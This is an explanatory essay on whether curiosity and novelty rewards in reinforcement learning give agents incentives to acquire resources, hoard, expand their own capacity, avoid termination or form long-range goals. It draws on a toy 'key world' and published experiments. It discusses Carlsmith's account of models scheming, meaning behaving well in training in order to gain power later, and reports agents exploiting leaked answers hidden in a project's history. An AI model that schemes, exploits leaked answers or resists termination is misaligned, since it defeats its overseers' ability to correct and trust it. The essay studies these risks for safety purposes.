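| Drink water | 9.3 | 52.1 | 48.7 | 80.0 |
| Collect a sapling | 50.2 | 34.1 | 25.5 | 86.6 |
| Collect wood | 24.4 | 49.6 | 46.8 | 92.7 |
| Place a table | 4.4 | 16.7 | 16.3 | 85.7 |
| Collect stone | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 42.7 |
| Collect coal | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 14.7 |
| Collect iron or diamonds | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

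Both agents without a task collected wood about twice as often as random play and built tables almost four times as often, but they collected fewer saplings than random play did. One possible reason is that wood soon leads to new objects, while a sapling takes many hundreds of steps to become food. Saplings are also so easy to find that they must have lost their novelty early.

Plan2Explore and DreamerV2 are the fairest pair to compare, because Hafner built the first on top of the second and kept the same settings. Plan2Explore, rewarded for novelty, collected wood in 46.8% of episodes and stone in 0.5%. DreamerV2, trained on Crafter's own reward, collected wood in 92.7% and stone in 42.7%. This difference is expected, because Crafter's reward is given for acquiring things. The percentages count episodes in which an agent got an item at least once, so they don't distinguish an agent that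 took one piece of wood from one that filled its inventory.

In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) found much the same gap with later methods. They trained one agent to cross from familiar into novel regions and another to visit varied states, and compared both with an agent rewarded for achievements. The achievement agent did better than the two novelty-seeking agents on most measures of exploration. A group of 24 adults, who played for up to 20 minutes without a stated goal or a visible score, outscored the novelty-seeking agents on every measure. Just over half of the adults had played Minecraft before, so they already knew what wood and stone were for. An agent that starts from nothing has to discover each use by chance before it can be rewarded for the novelty.

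Novelty bonuses may not be necessary for this kind of exploration. *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026) tested a training method with no novelty bonus in Craftax, an extended version of Crafter. With the game's reward, the method scored about as well as those that used RND.

### Moving boxes in hide-and-seek

The Crafter agents earned their bonus for anything unfamiliar. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) varied what the novelty bonus counted in an OpenAI study of hide-and-seek, *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*. The main experiment had no such bonus. Hiders earned reward for staying out of sight and seekers for spotting them, in a simulated space with boxes and ramps that either team could move or lock. After hundreds of millions of episodes, the hiders had learned to keep the seekers from using spare boxes by locking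 them before building a shelter.

Baker and colleagues then removed the game and trained agents in the same kind of space on a count bonus of 0.1/√n. When the program counted only the boxes' positions, the agents moved the boxes a lot. When it also counted the boxes' rotation and speed, they moved the boxes less. When it counted everything up to three agents could observe, box movement dropped substantially, and RND did only slightly better with the same observations.

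The key world suggests why. If the program counts the image on the screen as part of the state, sitting in the screen room is worth about 7.9 at the start of training, because each of the eight images counts as new. That is more than the locked rooms offer, and it takes no key. The more detail a program counts, the more novelty an agent can find without touching anything useful. The agents that moved boxes did so because the designers had based the bonus on where the boxes were. Even then, the bonus rewarded putting boxes in new places, so it gave no reason to keep them or to stop anyone else from having them. The hiders had such a reason because their task involved opponents.

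### When novelty makes a resource worth having

A novelty bonus favours gathering a resource if the resource leads to states that the program counts as new, and if the agent reaches those states soon enough for training to credit the pick-up. Wood in Crafter and the first keys in Montezuma's Revenge meet both conditions. The keys for the last two doors don't, because the agent reaches the new states too long after picking them up. In the experiment that counted everything, the boxes were one of many sources of novelty.

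How long the bonus keeps favouring the resource depends on how long the program remembers what the agent has seen. Some methods, such as E3B, a baseline in *Craftax* (2024), measure novelty afresh in each episode. With such a bonus in the key world, the eight locked rooms would be new again after every reset. Fetching the key to visit them would still be worth 3.86 in the thousandth episode, so training would keep reinforcing the habit of taking it. The environment can also make the bonus keep favouring a resource. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a research agenda, considers adding constraints such as limited energy to artificial environments. An agent that runs out of energy can't explore, so a novelty-seeking agent would have to keep gathering energy for as long as there was anything new to see.

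A newer kind of reward comes closer to making resources valuable for what they let an agent do. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (Mohamed, Ji and colleagues, 2026) rewards an agent for being in states whose future is hard to predict. In the ideal case, the reward is the uncertainty about which state comes later, measured as entropy, plus a term that favours states the agent has visited often. If an agent in the hall of the key world chooses evenly among its actions, it faces four possible outcomes without the key, or 2 bits of uncertainty, and eleven with it, or about 3.5 bits. The uncertainty term therefore rises as soon as the agent has the key, before it opens any door, and stays higher even after it has seen every room.

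In a version of Craftax close to the original Crafter, and with no task reward, Mohamed and colleagues' agent unlocked more achievements than agents trained with RND, prediction-error curiosity or E3B. In Crafter itself, it also beat a method that rewards distance from past states. They speculate that it beat that method because looking forward leads the agent to states with more possible futures. But the agent did not look far ahead in the Craftax runs, where the reward gave a state k steps ahead a weight of 0.3ᵏ, which is below 3% by the third step. That is enough for the agent to value a key in front of a locked door, but not a key it would need to save for later.

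## Does curiosity run out?

In the key world, an agent with a count bonus eventually has no reason to pick up the key, because the locked rooms lose their novelty. Curiosity would be fairly safe to reward if every kind faded like this. Whether it fades depends on whether the reward per step falls to zero, whether the total reward has a ceiling, and whether the world keeps supplying new material.

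With a count bonus of 1/√n, where n is the number of visits so far, the reward per visit falls towards zero, but the total grows without limit. The millionth visit earns only 0.001. The total grows roughly as 2√n, reaching about 19 after a hundred visits, 199 after ten thousand and 1,999 after a million. Some researchers have used 1/n instead. That total also has no limit, but it grows much more slowly and is only about 14 after a million visits.

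A shrinking bonus doesn't stop the agent by itself, either. If no other reward is available, 0.001 is still better than nothing, so the agent should keep touring the rooms forever. That changes if each move carries a penalty of 0.01 and staying put carries none. With γ = 0.9, going from one side room back to the hall and into another brings a total discounted penalty of 0.019 and earns 0.9 times the bonus. After about 2,240 visits to each room, the penalty outweighs the discounted bonus, and the agent does best to stay where it is.

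That assumes a fixed number of rooms. If a new room opened every day, the agent could collect another reward of 1 every day and would never settle. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) argue in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* that count-based rewards lead to stagnation when an agent can encounter everything in its world many times. They point out that when it can't, the reward depends entirely on which things the program treats as similar.

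### The noisy-TV problem

Prediction error doesn't have to shrink at all. The best possible prediction for the key world's screen gives each of the eight images a probability of 1/8. If we measure surprise as −log₂ of the probability the agent gave to the image it then saw, every image brings 3 bits of surprise, however long the agent watches. Sitting in the screen room is therefore always worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 bits.

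Suppose the first sight of each locked room is worth 10 bits and later visits are worth nothing. The first tour of the locked rooms is then worth 38.6 bits, more than the screen's 30, so the agent fetches the key. After the tour, the screen is still worth 30 bits, so the agent goes to the screen room and stays there.

Burda and colleagues did not see this happen in the games they used for their large-scale study of curiosity, so they built a test for it. Their agent had to cross a simulated 3D maze of nine rooms to reach a goal worth a reward of 1. Agents with only the task reward never found the goal, while agents that also had a curiosity bonus usually learned to reach it every time. They then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. Learning became drastically slower, although some agents with both rewards did reach the goal consistently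 if training went on long enough.

The problem can arise without a television. Burda and colleagues, in their work on RND, ran a version of their agent that earned its bonus for errors in predicting the next screen. In Montezuma's Revenge, this agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The researchers had set the game to repeat the previous action at random a quarter of the time, so an agent near the edge of a room could not predict whether one more step would take it across. The prediction-error agent averaged 400 points, about a twentieth of RND's average. In Private Eye, where it behaved similarly, it averaged 33.

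RND avoids this problem because its fixed target network leaves no random outcome to predict. In the key world, the RND predictor would learn all eight images, and the screen would then no longer produce a reward.

The agent that went back and forth never ran out of reward, even though it had stopped finding anything new. A reward that never runs out can therefore produce an agent that acquires very little.

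### Rewarding progress instead of error

Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, identified this trap and proposed a way out. Schmidhuber had previously suggested rewarding an agent whenever its world model, the network that predicts what will happen next, made a mistake. The new proposal was to reward the agent for improving the model:

reward = error before learning − error after learning

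In the 1991 system, a second network estimates how reliable the model's predictions are in each situation. The agent's reward is the change in that estimate, so it is negative when the estimate falls. Schmidhuber tested this in a world of 100 states whose reactions were partly random and partly predictable. The model's error on the predictable reactions fell up to ten times faster than with random search, because the agent soon concentrated on states where the model could still improve.

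Such an agent can gain very little in the screen room. Suppose it starts out believing that one image appears half the time and that the other seven share the rest equally. Its average surprise is then 3.46 bits. As it learns the true frequencies, this falls to 3 bits and stays there, so the agent can gain at most 0.46 bits of progress.

The same reasoning puts a ceiling on the total. If e₀ is the error at the start and eₙ is the error after n rounds of learning, the rewards add up to

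(e₀ − e₁) + (e₁ − e₂) + … + (eₙ₋₁ − eₙ) = e₀ − eₙ

which can't exceed the error the agent started with.

| Reward | Reward per step in the key world, in the long run | Total over an endless run |
|---|---|---|
| Count bonus of 1/√n | Falls to zero | No limit |
| Prediction error | Stays at 3 bits in the screen room | No limit |
| Learning progress | Falls to zero | At most the starting error |

Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, extended the idea from prediction to compression, proposing that data interests an observer as long as the observer keeps finding shorter ways to describe it. A dark room is boring because the observer already has the shortest description of it, and white noise is boring because it can't be compressed. By this measure, Newton's law of gravity was a large discovery because one short rule shortened the description of many falling objects.

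This version makes a large store of data valuable. The agent's reward is the number of bits it saves on its entire history, so a rule that saves one bit per observation earns a thousand times more if the agent has stored a million observations than if it has stored a thousand. Schmidhuber's design keeps everything automatically, but if a policy could choose what to keep, this objective would give it a reason to hoard data.

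Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan developed learning progress for robots, then proposed that the human brain does something similar, so that a person's curiosity about a task rises and falls with how quickly they are improving at it. *The Curious U*, a review of theories of information-seeking, notes that their theory doesn't specify how to calculate progress, so several quite different mechanisms could fit it. Researchers also use learning progress to choose which goals an agent should practise.

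### Why progress is hard to measure

An agent can measure its prediction error from a single observation, but to measure its progress it has to compare two versions of its model. Herrmann and Schmidhuber list several obstacles to predicting progress. As the agent learns, different data become interesting. Finding out how much a model learns from a piece of data may take a whole round of training. And when a model learns from a large batch of data, it is very hard to tell which items helped.

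Unless an agent can generalise from similar rooms, measured progress also gives it no reason to fetch the key to a locked room it has never entered, because it has made no progress there yet. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore ask whether past progress predicts future progress. They consider a learner that searches for shorter descriptions of some data using increasingly complex models, and prove that the chance of another breakthrough roughly halves with each bit of complexity added since the last one. After ten bits without a breakthrough, another is about a thousand times less likely.

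The proof concerns idealised learners with impossibly long computing times and depends on assumptions about which data the world is likely to contain, but Herrmann and Schmidhuber report the same pattern in small programs run on three simple kinds of computer. This pattern supports dropping subjects that have stopped yielding anything, although some data will always have structure that appears only after a long wait.

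Another approach keeps prediction error as the reward but subtracts the part that learning can't remove. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, train a network to predict both the next state and how much that state is likely to vary:

reward = (actual state − predicted state)² − η × predicted variance

η sets how much of the predicted variance to subtract from the prediction error. With η = 1, watching the screen gives no reward on average once the network has learned how much the screen varies. In small grid worlds with a noisy television that the agent could operate, this agent explored widely, while an agent rewarded for plain prediction error did not.

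The network still has to learn the variance first, and until it does, the noise attracts the agent. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* measured this delay using images of handwritten digits, where a 0 was always followed by the same image and a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. The variance method's reward took about 400 training steps to reach zero, and until then it would have drawn an agent to the random case. The paper's own method, which rewards learning progress, took about 150 steps and gave similar rewards in both cases throughout. It compares the model's current error with a second network's estimate of what the error would have been before the last update. The estimate is necessary because directly comparing two models on one observation can give a negative result even when the model has learned something.

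Without added noise, the learning-progress agent explored less than several rivals in a simulation of a car on a hill. It covered 77% of the possible states, while they covered about 90%. When the researchers added an action that replaced the agent's view with random numbers, its coverage fell to 67%, which was the highest of any method. One rival dropped from 91% to 13%.

### Is learning progress satiable?

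These results suggest a safety argument for rewarding learning progress. If learning progress falls to zero once an agent has understood its surroundings, the agent should eventually have no incentive to acquire more, unlike one that gets a fixed reward for every new thing it collects.

The argument holds in the key world, where the agent gets no more reward from the key or the screen once it can predict everything predictable there. But "enough" depends on what the agent has found so far. When *Beyond Noisy-TVs* tested its agent in Montezuma's Revenge, the reward fell gradually as exploration slowed, then rose sharply at around 20 million steps when the agent entered a region it had never seen. Until then the agent had looked sated, though it had only run out of new things within reach.

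Hunger is satiable in a stronger sense than curiosity, because the body sets how much food is enough. *Boredom-Driven Curious Learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients* describes a similar distinction between homeostatic motivation, which keeps an organism in a comfort zone of predictable states, and heterostatic motivation, such as curiosity, which drives it out. In the paper's algorithm, satisfying curiosity enlarges the comfort zone, and knowledge of the larger zone then helps trigger further exploration.

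Forgetting can also renew the reward. Suppose an agent learns to predict one room, forgets it while studying another, and then returns to learn it again. If the reward subtracts what the agent forgets from what it learns, the agent gains nothing overall by relearning the room. But many practical measures include only the prediction error where the agent currently is, so they would leave out the forgetting and reward the same learning twice. An agent with a poor memory could then keep earning reward indefinitely by moving back and forth between two rooms.

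An agent can even produce its own supply of things to learn. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, define a reward that they call interactivity. In practice, they calculate it by comparing two copies of the agent's predictor:

reward = error of a frozen copy − error of a copy that keeps learning

They prove that an agent seeking this reward does worse if it stops learning and that its maximum reward rises with its capacity. In their experiment, the agent observed only its own actions. A policy made of linear layers kept getting reward by producing slowly changing waves, which the predictor could follow only by continuing to learn. Adding layers raised the reward a lot, and widening them raised it a little.

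The same experiment gives some reason to doubt that curiosity will last in practice. A policy with ReLU units, a standard nonlinear design, could not sustain the reward, and its actions showed no predictable pattern. No agent could enlarge itself, since Lewandowski and colleagues set the size of each network. The experiment also gave the agents nothing outside themselves to acquire, so even the successful policy made no such gains.

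The prospect is more worrying when an agent can expand its own capacity. Csaky (2026), in *Artificial Agency Program*, a research agenda, argues that curiosity creates pressure for "capability expansion". If an agent's senses, actions, memory or computing power limit how fast it can learn, it should prefer to relax whichever limit holds it back most, provided the cost is low enough. Csaky's objective is the discounted sum over time of

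learning progress − costs of observing, acting, computing and remembering

The key world shows how this could undo satiation. Suppose each locked room contains a pattern worth 1 in learning progress, but the agent's network is so small that it can learn only half of each. After it has done so, its reward is zero. Now suppose that the hall also contains a memory upgrade, which takes one action to install and lets the agent learn the rest. For an agent in the hall with the key, installing the upgrade and touring the rooms again is worth

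0.9 × 0.5 × (1 + 0.9² + … + 0.9¹⁴) = 1.93

An agent whose curiosity seemed to have run out now has a reason to acquire more memory at any price below 1.93. If it had already learned the patterns completely, the extra memory would be worth nothing to it.

Rewarding learning progress makes extra capacity valuable when the world contains more than the agent can currently learn, as the internet and most places outside a laboratory do. But Csaky predicts that an agent will invest in better senses, actions and communication only until the costs outweigh the benefits, and would count it as evidence against the theory if agents never invested, or overinvested, regardless of the costs. Nobody has yet tested agents in this way, and Csaky presents the expansion as something to aim for, within a system that includes the people using it. The predictions also concern what the objective favours, but a policy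 would learn to seek upgrades only if training let it install some and then rewarded it for the learning that followed.

A reward for learning progress remains more restrained than one for prediction error in one respect, because it gives an agent no reason to stay with something it can't learn or to keep a key to rooms it already fully understands. But it runs out only for a given learner in a given world, so a safety argument that relies on it running out has to show that neither the learner nor the world will grow.

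### Does rescaling undo the decline?

Even a bonus designed to fade may not fade in the form the policy receives. In both of their curiosity studies, Burda and colleagues divide the intrinsic reward by a running estimate of the standard deviation of its returns. They do this because the raw bonus varies greatly in size between games and during training, which makes it hard to find settings that work throughout.

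The effect depends on how far back the running estimate goes. If it covers only recent rewards, halving every bonus soon halves the divisor too, and the decline disappears. An estimate based on a longer history preserves more of the decline, but can still remove much of it. For example, between the hundredth visit and the millionth, a count bonus of 1/√n falls a hundredfold, from 0.1 to 0.001. When divided by the standard deviation of all the bonuses so far, it falls only from 0.76 to 0.31.

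Dividing every bonus by the same number doesn't change which room is best to visit, so an agent with no other rewards or penalties should behave as before. Rescaling matters when something competes with the bonus. With a penalty of 0.01 per move, the raw bonus stopped making further tours of the key world worthwhile after about 2,240 visits to each room. The rescaled bonus would keep them worthwhile until the number of visits was nearly a thousand digits long.

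RND uses the standard deviation of returns rather than of single bonuses, so these figures only illustrate the effect. Burda and colleagues say that RND's intrinsic reward disappears over time, and that the policy has to learn to exploit it while it lasts. This is true of any one place, which loses its appeal compared with newer ones however the bonus is scaled. It is less clear that the bonus as a whole fades relative to the game's own reward.

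Rescaling could do more harm to a learning-progress reward. Once the agent has learned everything it can, the measured progress consists of small random errors, and dividing by their standard deviation would magnify them into a full-sized reward. A designer who wants curiosity to run out could avoid both problems by fixing the divisor early in training. Rewards from different games would still be on a similar scale, but they could shrink as the agent learned.

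## Does counting reward past the end of an episode teach longer-range goals?

How far ahead a curiosity bonus counts also depends on how the training algorithm handles the end of an episode. Normally the return stops there, so an agent that dies in a video game gets no credit for anything it finds in the next game. Burda and colleagues changed this for the RND bonus by counting novelty in later games towards the value of actions in the current one. This incentive to look past the reset doesn't necessarily teach the agent long-range goals, but an agent that had them would have more reason to gather things for later.

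### A return that ignores "game over"

Burda and colleagues explain the change with the example of Alice, a player attempting a tricky manoeuvre to reach what may be a secret room. If her return stopped at game over, she would lose every future discovery by failing, and she might never take the risk. In reality, she would lose only the time it takes to replay the dull early part of the game. Cutting off the return can also leak information about the task. Game over usually means failure, so an agent that loses all future novelty when it dies learns to stay alive, which is much of what the game requires.

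They kept the game's own reward episodic because an agent could otherwise collect an easy reward near the start, get itself killed and repeat. In the key world, if picking up the key earned a task reward of 1, an agent with a non-episodic task return could take the key, leave through the exit and start again. With γ = 0.9, repeating this loop would give a return of 1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … ≈ 5.26, while an episodic return would count only the first key.

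The algorithm therefore keeps two value estimates, which predict the task return and the novelty return separately, and adds them:

V = V_E + V_I

Training moves each estimate towards a target. In the simplest, one-step form, with e for the task reward and i for the novelty bonus, the targets when a game ends are

target for V_E = e

target for V_I = i + γ_I × V_I(first state of the next game)

The task and novelty targets both include the discounted value of the next state, except at game over, when only the novelty target includes it. Estimating the two values separately also allows separate discount factors, γ_E and γ_I.

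When Burda and colleagues trained agents on novelty alone in Montezuma's Revenge, those with the non-episodic return found more rooms than those with the episodic return. Raising γ_I from 0.99 to 0.999 led them to find still more. With the game's reward added, the non-episodic agents scored about the same as the episodic ones and still found more rooms, but the difference was smaller, probably because the game's reward kept useful behaviour going in either case.

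When the agents had both rewards, raising the discount factor γ_E to 0.999 greatly improved the score, but raising γ_I to 0.999 as well made it worse. One possible reason is that distant states are often no longer novel by the time the policy has learned to reach them.

The non-episodic return also has a shorter horizon than its name suggests. At γ_I = 0.99, novelty 100 steps away counts for 37% of its full value, and novelty 1,000 steps away for 0.004%. A game could last up to 4,500 steps, so for most of a long game, novelty in the next game has almost no influence on what the agent does.

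### What does ending an episode cost?

Suppose the first visit to each locked room in the key world earns a novelty bonus of 1, and nothing else earns one any more. The table shows what the agent can expect to earn for carrying on and for leaving through the exit.

| Agent's position | Carry on | Exit, episodic novelty | Exit, non-episodic novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall, without the key | 3.86 | 0 | 3.47 |
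| Hall, with the key | 4.29 | 0 | 3.47 |

With an episodic return, an agent that leaves loses all later reward. With a non-episodic return, leaving without the key only delays the tour by one step, which lowers the return by 0.39. Leaving with the key lowers it by 0.81, because the agent has to fetch the key again.

The non-episodic return therefore counts rewards further into the future but weakens the incentive to avoid termination. If the exit gives a task reward of 1, leaving at once is worth 1 + 3.47 = 4.47, more than the 4.03 for touring first and then leaving. With an episodic return, leaving at once would be worth only 1. If the agent always left at once, it would never make the tour, so V_I would fall and touring would become the better choice again. The weaker incentive to avoid dying may also help explain why the RND agent played so close to moving skulls and laser gates.

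Even when novelty reward counts past the end of an episode, an agent loses more by dying if its progress takes longer to rebuild. If it needs 100 steps to get back to where it died, then at γ_I = 0.99 dying reduces the discounted value of the novelty it was about to collect by 63%. It therefore still has reason to protect a position or a tool that is hard to replace. A reset also differs from a shutdown because a new episode always follows it, so this kind of training gives the policy no experience of an ending that is final.

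### What survives a reset?

When Montezuma's Revenge restarts, the agent loses everything it has gathered, including its keys. Only its policy weights, value estimates and RND predictor carry over. Even a non-episodic return therefore gives the agent no reason to be holding keys when the game ends.

In an environment that never resets, an object stays useful for as long as the agent holds it. In *Ecological Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Co-Reyes, Sanjeev and colleagues trained agents through a single unbroken life, in tasks such as gathering ingredients for a salad. In static worlds, the agents got stuck in corners and hardly ever earned a reward. They learned much better when the world changed by itself, for example when ingredients often grew in new places. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026), a survey, reports that tests in newer continuing environments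 such as AgarCL mostly show that the problem is still hard. These tests don't yet demonstrate that agents have persistent memory or can credit actions for their distant consequences.

Many AI agents now work somewhere in between, moving from task to task in a workspace where files, accounts and tools remain. In the key world, suppose the agent can take one extra action to save the key, so that it starts every later episode with it. If the goal is always in a locked room, saving lowers the current episode's return from 0.9 to 0.81 and raises each later one from 0.9 to 1. Saving is never worthwhile under an objective that stops at the end of the episode. If the next episode counts for 0.6 as much as the current one and the one after that for 0.36, saving gains 0.096 over those two episodes and loses 0.09 in the current one, so it is just worthwhile.

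Those are the weights that Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, used by default when they trained a small language model. Their method, LaMer, gives the model up to three attempts at the same task, each from the same starting state. After a failed attempt, the model writes a reflection, which stays in its context for the next one. The return for an action is

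G = return from the rest of this attempt + 0.6 × return of the next attempt + 0.6² × return of the one after

The table shows the percentage of tasks the model solved on its first attempt and within three attempts when trained with LaMer and with the strongest standard reinforcement learning method tested.

| | Standard, first | Standard, within three | LaMer, first | LaMer, within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
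| Sokoban (box-pushing puzzles) | 41.6 | 44.1 | 42.4 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | 52.0 | 55.1 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| Webshop (online shopping) | 73.4 | 75.2 | 67.8 | 89.1 |

In two of the three tasks, LaMer's model did worse at first and much better later, as expected if it used early attempts to learn. It also behaved more variedly than the standard model, though less so than before any training. This is good evidence that rewarding later attempts can teach a policy to gather information for them. It isn't evidence of hoarding, since only text passed from one attempt to the next, and the model did better when it kept only its reflections than when it also kept the full record.

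*MAGE* (2026), a related method, instead rewards each attempt for improvement, measured as its score minus the previous attempt's score. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the last attempt's score, because the earlier scores cancel, as they do with rewards for learning progress. An early attempt therefore affects the total only through what the agent learns from it.

### Agents that keep their files

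In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) studied agents whose possessions also persist. They gave language models up to 40 tasks in one session, with the conversation and the agent's home directory carrying over between tasks. Some tasks used a simulated smartphone and others involved repairing software. In the smartphone tasks, models wrote small programs unprompted, saved them and reused them later. The share of their actions that ran such programs was up to four times as high as when each task started afresh.

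Saving programs mostly reduced the models' work, though it looks like acquisition. The models produced 20–60% less text per task and inspected 24–32% fewer files in the software tasks. Saved programs sometimes caused errors. One stopped reading a contact list after 130 entries, and later tasks repeated the mistake. Froger and colleagues measured success, effort and program use, which can't show whether an agent saved more programs than it would need.

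They also trained a 30-billion-parameter model, Muse Glimmer, inside such sessions. Each training run started from a long existing history and continued for six tasks. The reward for every task but the last was

0.85 × the task's own score + 0.15 × the average score of the later tasks

On software repair, which this training did not include, the model's success rate in long sessions rose from 25.6% to 42.0%. Most of the gain came from practice at working with a long history. A version trained on single tasks, with the long history but no later tasks to earn credit from, reached 41.3%, so the credit for later tasks contributed little.

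With these weights, saving the key in the key world would not be worthwhile, because the agent would lose 0.077 and gain 0.015. But the real tasks give reward for success, not speed, so saving a useful file loses the agent no reward as long as it still finishes. Even a small credit for later tasks can then make saving the file worthwhile.

An agent that persists across tasks can also keep things nobody wanted it to acquire. In a pilot run that Froger and colleagues left out of their results, a setup error left the correct repairs in a hidden part of the project's history. The agents found them during the early tasks and reached 100% success by the third. This never happened when each task started afresh, because the reset erased the discovery. Carrying the discovery forward required the agents to remember what had worked, but it did not require any reward for later tasks.

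### Hidden incentives across episodes

The experiments so far deliberately counted later reward. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) asked whether training could favour giving up present reward for later reward even when the designer had set it to count only the present. Auto-induced distributional shift happens when an algorithm changes its own future inputs, as when a news recommender makes its readers easier to predict. They call the incentive to cause this shift hidden if the algorithm learns as though the incentive didn't exist.

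Their test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous action:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the immediate reward by 0.5 and lowers the next step's reward by 1. With the discount factor γ set to 0, only the immediate reward counts, so the agent should defect, and a simple policy-gradient method did learn to. Population-based training adds an outer loop that trains many agents side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With this loop added and the reward and discount factor unchanged, many agents learned to cooperate, especially in large populations with frequent replacement.

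The outer loop can reveal the incentive in two ways. If it compares agents after several steps, cooperators have had time to benefit. If it compares them after every step, cooperators still tend to score well because they probably cooperated on the previous step too. A similar correlation affected Q-learning, a method that estimates the average reward of each action, even without an outer loop. In 10 of 30 runs, the Q-learning agent kept cooperating most of the time. This happened only from a starting point the researchers chose to make it possible, and otherwise the agent always defected.

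Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, moves each agent to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another agent receives the benefit of its sacrifice. Cooperation fell to near the level without an outer loop, although it still reached 20% at times in small populations with replacement after every step. No Q-learning agent cooperated most of the time. Swapping failed in a simulated news service, where population-based training had made the recommender change its readers' interests faster. The copies of the service grew different from one another, and Krueger and colleagues think swapping doesn't suit such cases.

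A similar outer loop could teach agents to save the key, even if each agent's own reward stopped at the end of the episode. But the policy in the prisoner's dilemma is a single number, the probability of defecting, so it can't represent the next step. Training gave it a habit that brings reward later, which is much simpler than a goal about the future.

### Beyond-episode goals

Carlsmith (2023) distinguishes two kinds of episode in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AIs might behave well in training in order to gain power later. An *intuitive episode* is whatever unit people choose to call an episode, such as one game of chess. The *incentivized episode* is the period after an action over which training directly pressures a model to care about consequences. A beyond-episode goal concerns what happens after the incentivized episode. Carlsmith stresses that finding where that episode ends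 requires looking closely at the training.

With the non-episodic novelty return, the incentivized episode continues into the next game. Training therefore rewards an agent for giving up a little novelty now to find more just after a reset, so this behavior doesn't require a beyond-episode goal. An agent trained at γ_I = 0.99 would show such a goal if it gave up novelty now for discoveries 5,000 steps away.

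Carlsmith's main reason for expecting longer-range goals is that goals don't have time limits by default. A model that has five minutes to solve a maths problem may simply learn to want the problem solved, at any time. Models may also measure time in steps or words, so a time limit they learn in training need not match any fixed period in the world. And a model that starts with a mix of impulses might, on reflection, turn them into one long-term aim. People sometimes do this, although Carlsmith doubts that they are a good guide to AI.

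The main reason to doubt that training teaches beyond-episode goals is that it doesn't directly reward them, and it penalises them whenever pursuing them reduces reward within the episode. For example, a model given five minutes to work on a problem would score badly if it spent them writing an open letter urging the world to solve the problem this century. Designers can deliberately create such conflicts and train against the long-term choice. Carlsmith warns that this becomes less reliable once a model understands how its training works, since it might then make the short-term choice to protect its long-term goal.

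In the key world, ordinary training might not distinguish a policy that aims to reach new rooms soon from one that aims to reach as many as possible, however long that takes, because both fetch the key and make the tour. A designer could separate them by offering a hundred new rooms that open after fifty steps, but only to an agent that leaves the eight locked rooms alone. At γ = 0.9, the discounted reward is at most 0.52 for the hundred rooms and 4.29 for the tour. Training would penalise waiting for the hundred rooms only if it included such a choice.

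Carlsmith describes two ways curiosity could become long-range. A model trained to do science might come to want to understand as much of the universe as possible, and then behave well in training so that it could pursue this goal later. Or training might make a model's short-term curiosity longer-range because this gives the model a motive to score well. Carlsmith is unsure whether the second could happen, since training changes a model in tiny steps and slightly longer-range curiosity may bring no benefit. But Carlsmith thinks that deliberately training models on long tasks makes goals that extend beyond the episode more likely.

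Both stories are conjecture. Experiments have shown that a non-episodic return changes how an agent explores, that rewarding later attempts teaches a language model to learn from early ones, and that an outer loop can favour sacrifices nobody intended. In each case the behaviour paid off within the period over which some part of the training selected behaviour. None of the experiments tested whether a policy keeps investing when the benefit would fall outside that period.

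LaMer's setup would suit such a test. One could train a model on series of three episodes in which it can save something useful, telling it each time which episode it is in, and then tell it that a fourth episode will follow the third. During training, saving in the third episode never increased the reward, and in the key world it reduced the reward by 0.09. If the model began to save in the third episode when told of a fourth, it would be applying what it had learned to a longer horizon. If it also saved when told that nothing would follow, habit would be the more likely explanation.

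## Do coverage and skill-discovery rewards teach an agent to spread?

A novelty bonus rewards an agent for reaching individual states it has rarely seen. Designers can also reward how widely the agent's behaviour spreads overall. Coverage objectives reward a policy for visiting all states about equally often, while skill discovery trains it to produce many distinguishable behaviours. Neither objective includes a term for resources, but an agent may need tools to reach some states.

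### Visiting every state equally often

State-entropy maximisation rewards a policy for spreading its visits evenly. If p(s) is the share of visits that go to state s, the entropy is

H(s) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

The entropy of the states an agent visits is zero if the agent is always in the same state, and highest when all states are equally common. During training, a program estimates p(s), the probability of each state s, and the policy earns about −log₂ p(s) for visiting that state. As the policy learns to visit rare states more often, the program updates its estimates. For robot poses and camera images, the program often measures how far a state is from its nearest neighbours instead, as novelty search does. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) points out that such estimates become less accurate for teams, because the number of joint observations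 grows so quickly.

In the key world, let the state be where an episode ends and whether the agent has the key. There are 14 states, because the agent can end in the hall, the exit or the screen room with or without the key, or in one of the eight locked rooms, which it can enter only with the key. Entropy is highest, at log₂ 14 = 3.81 bits, when all 14 states are equally common. The agent then ends 8 in 14 episodes inside a locked room and 11 in 14 holding the key.

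This incentive persists, whereas a count bonus fades. If the agent visits the locked rooms less often, each visit earns more reward. A penalty of 0.01 per move eventually stopped the agent with a count bonus, but here it would barely change how often the agent takes the key, however long training lasted. On the other hand, an agent that took the key every time would reach only 11 of the states and score at most 3.46 bits. Full coverage requires the agent to leave the key behind in some episodes, so the reward discourages hoarding the key in every episode.

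### Skills that a classifier can tell apart

In skill discovery, the policy receives an extra input, z, which says which skill to perform and usually stays fixed for a whole episode. Mutual information measures how much the agent's states reveal about the skill:

I(s; z) = H(z) − H(z|s)

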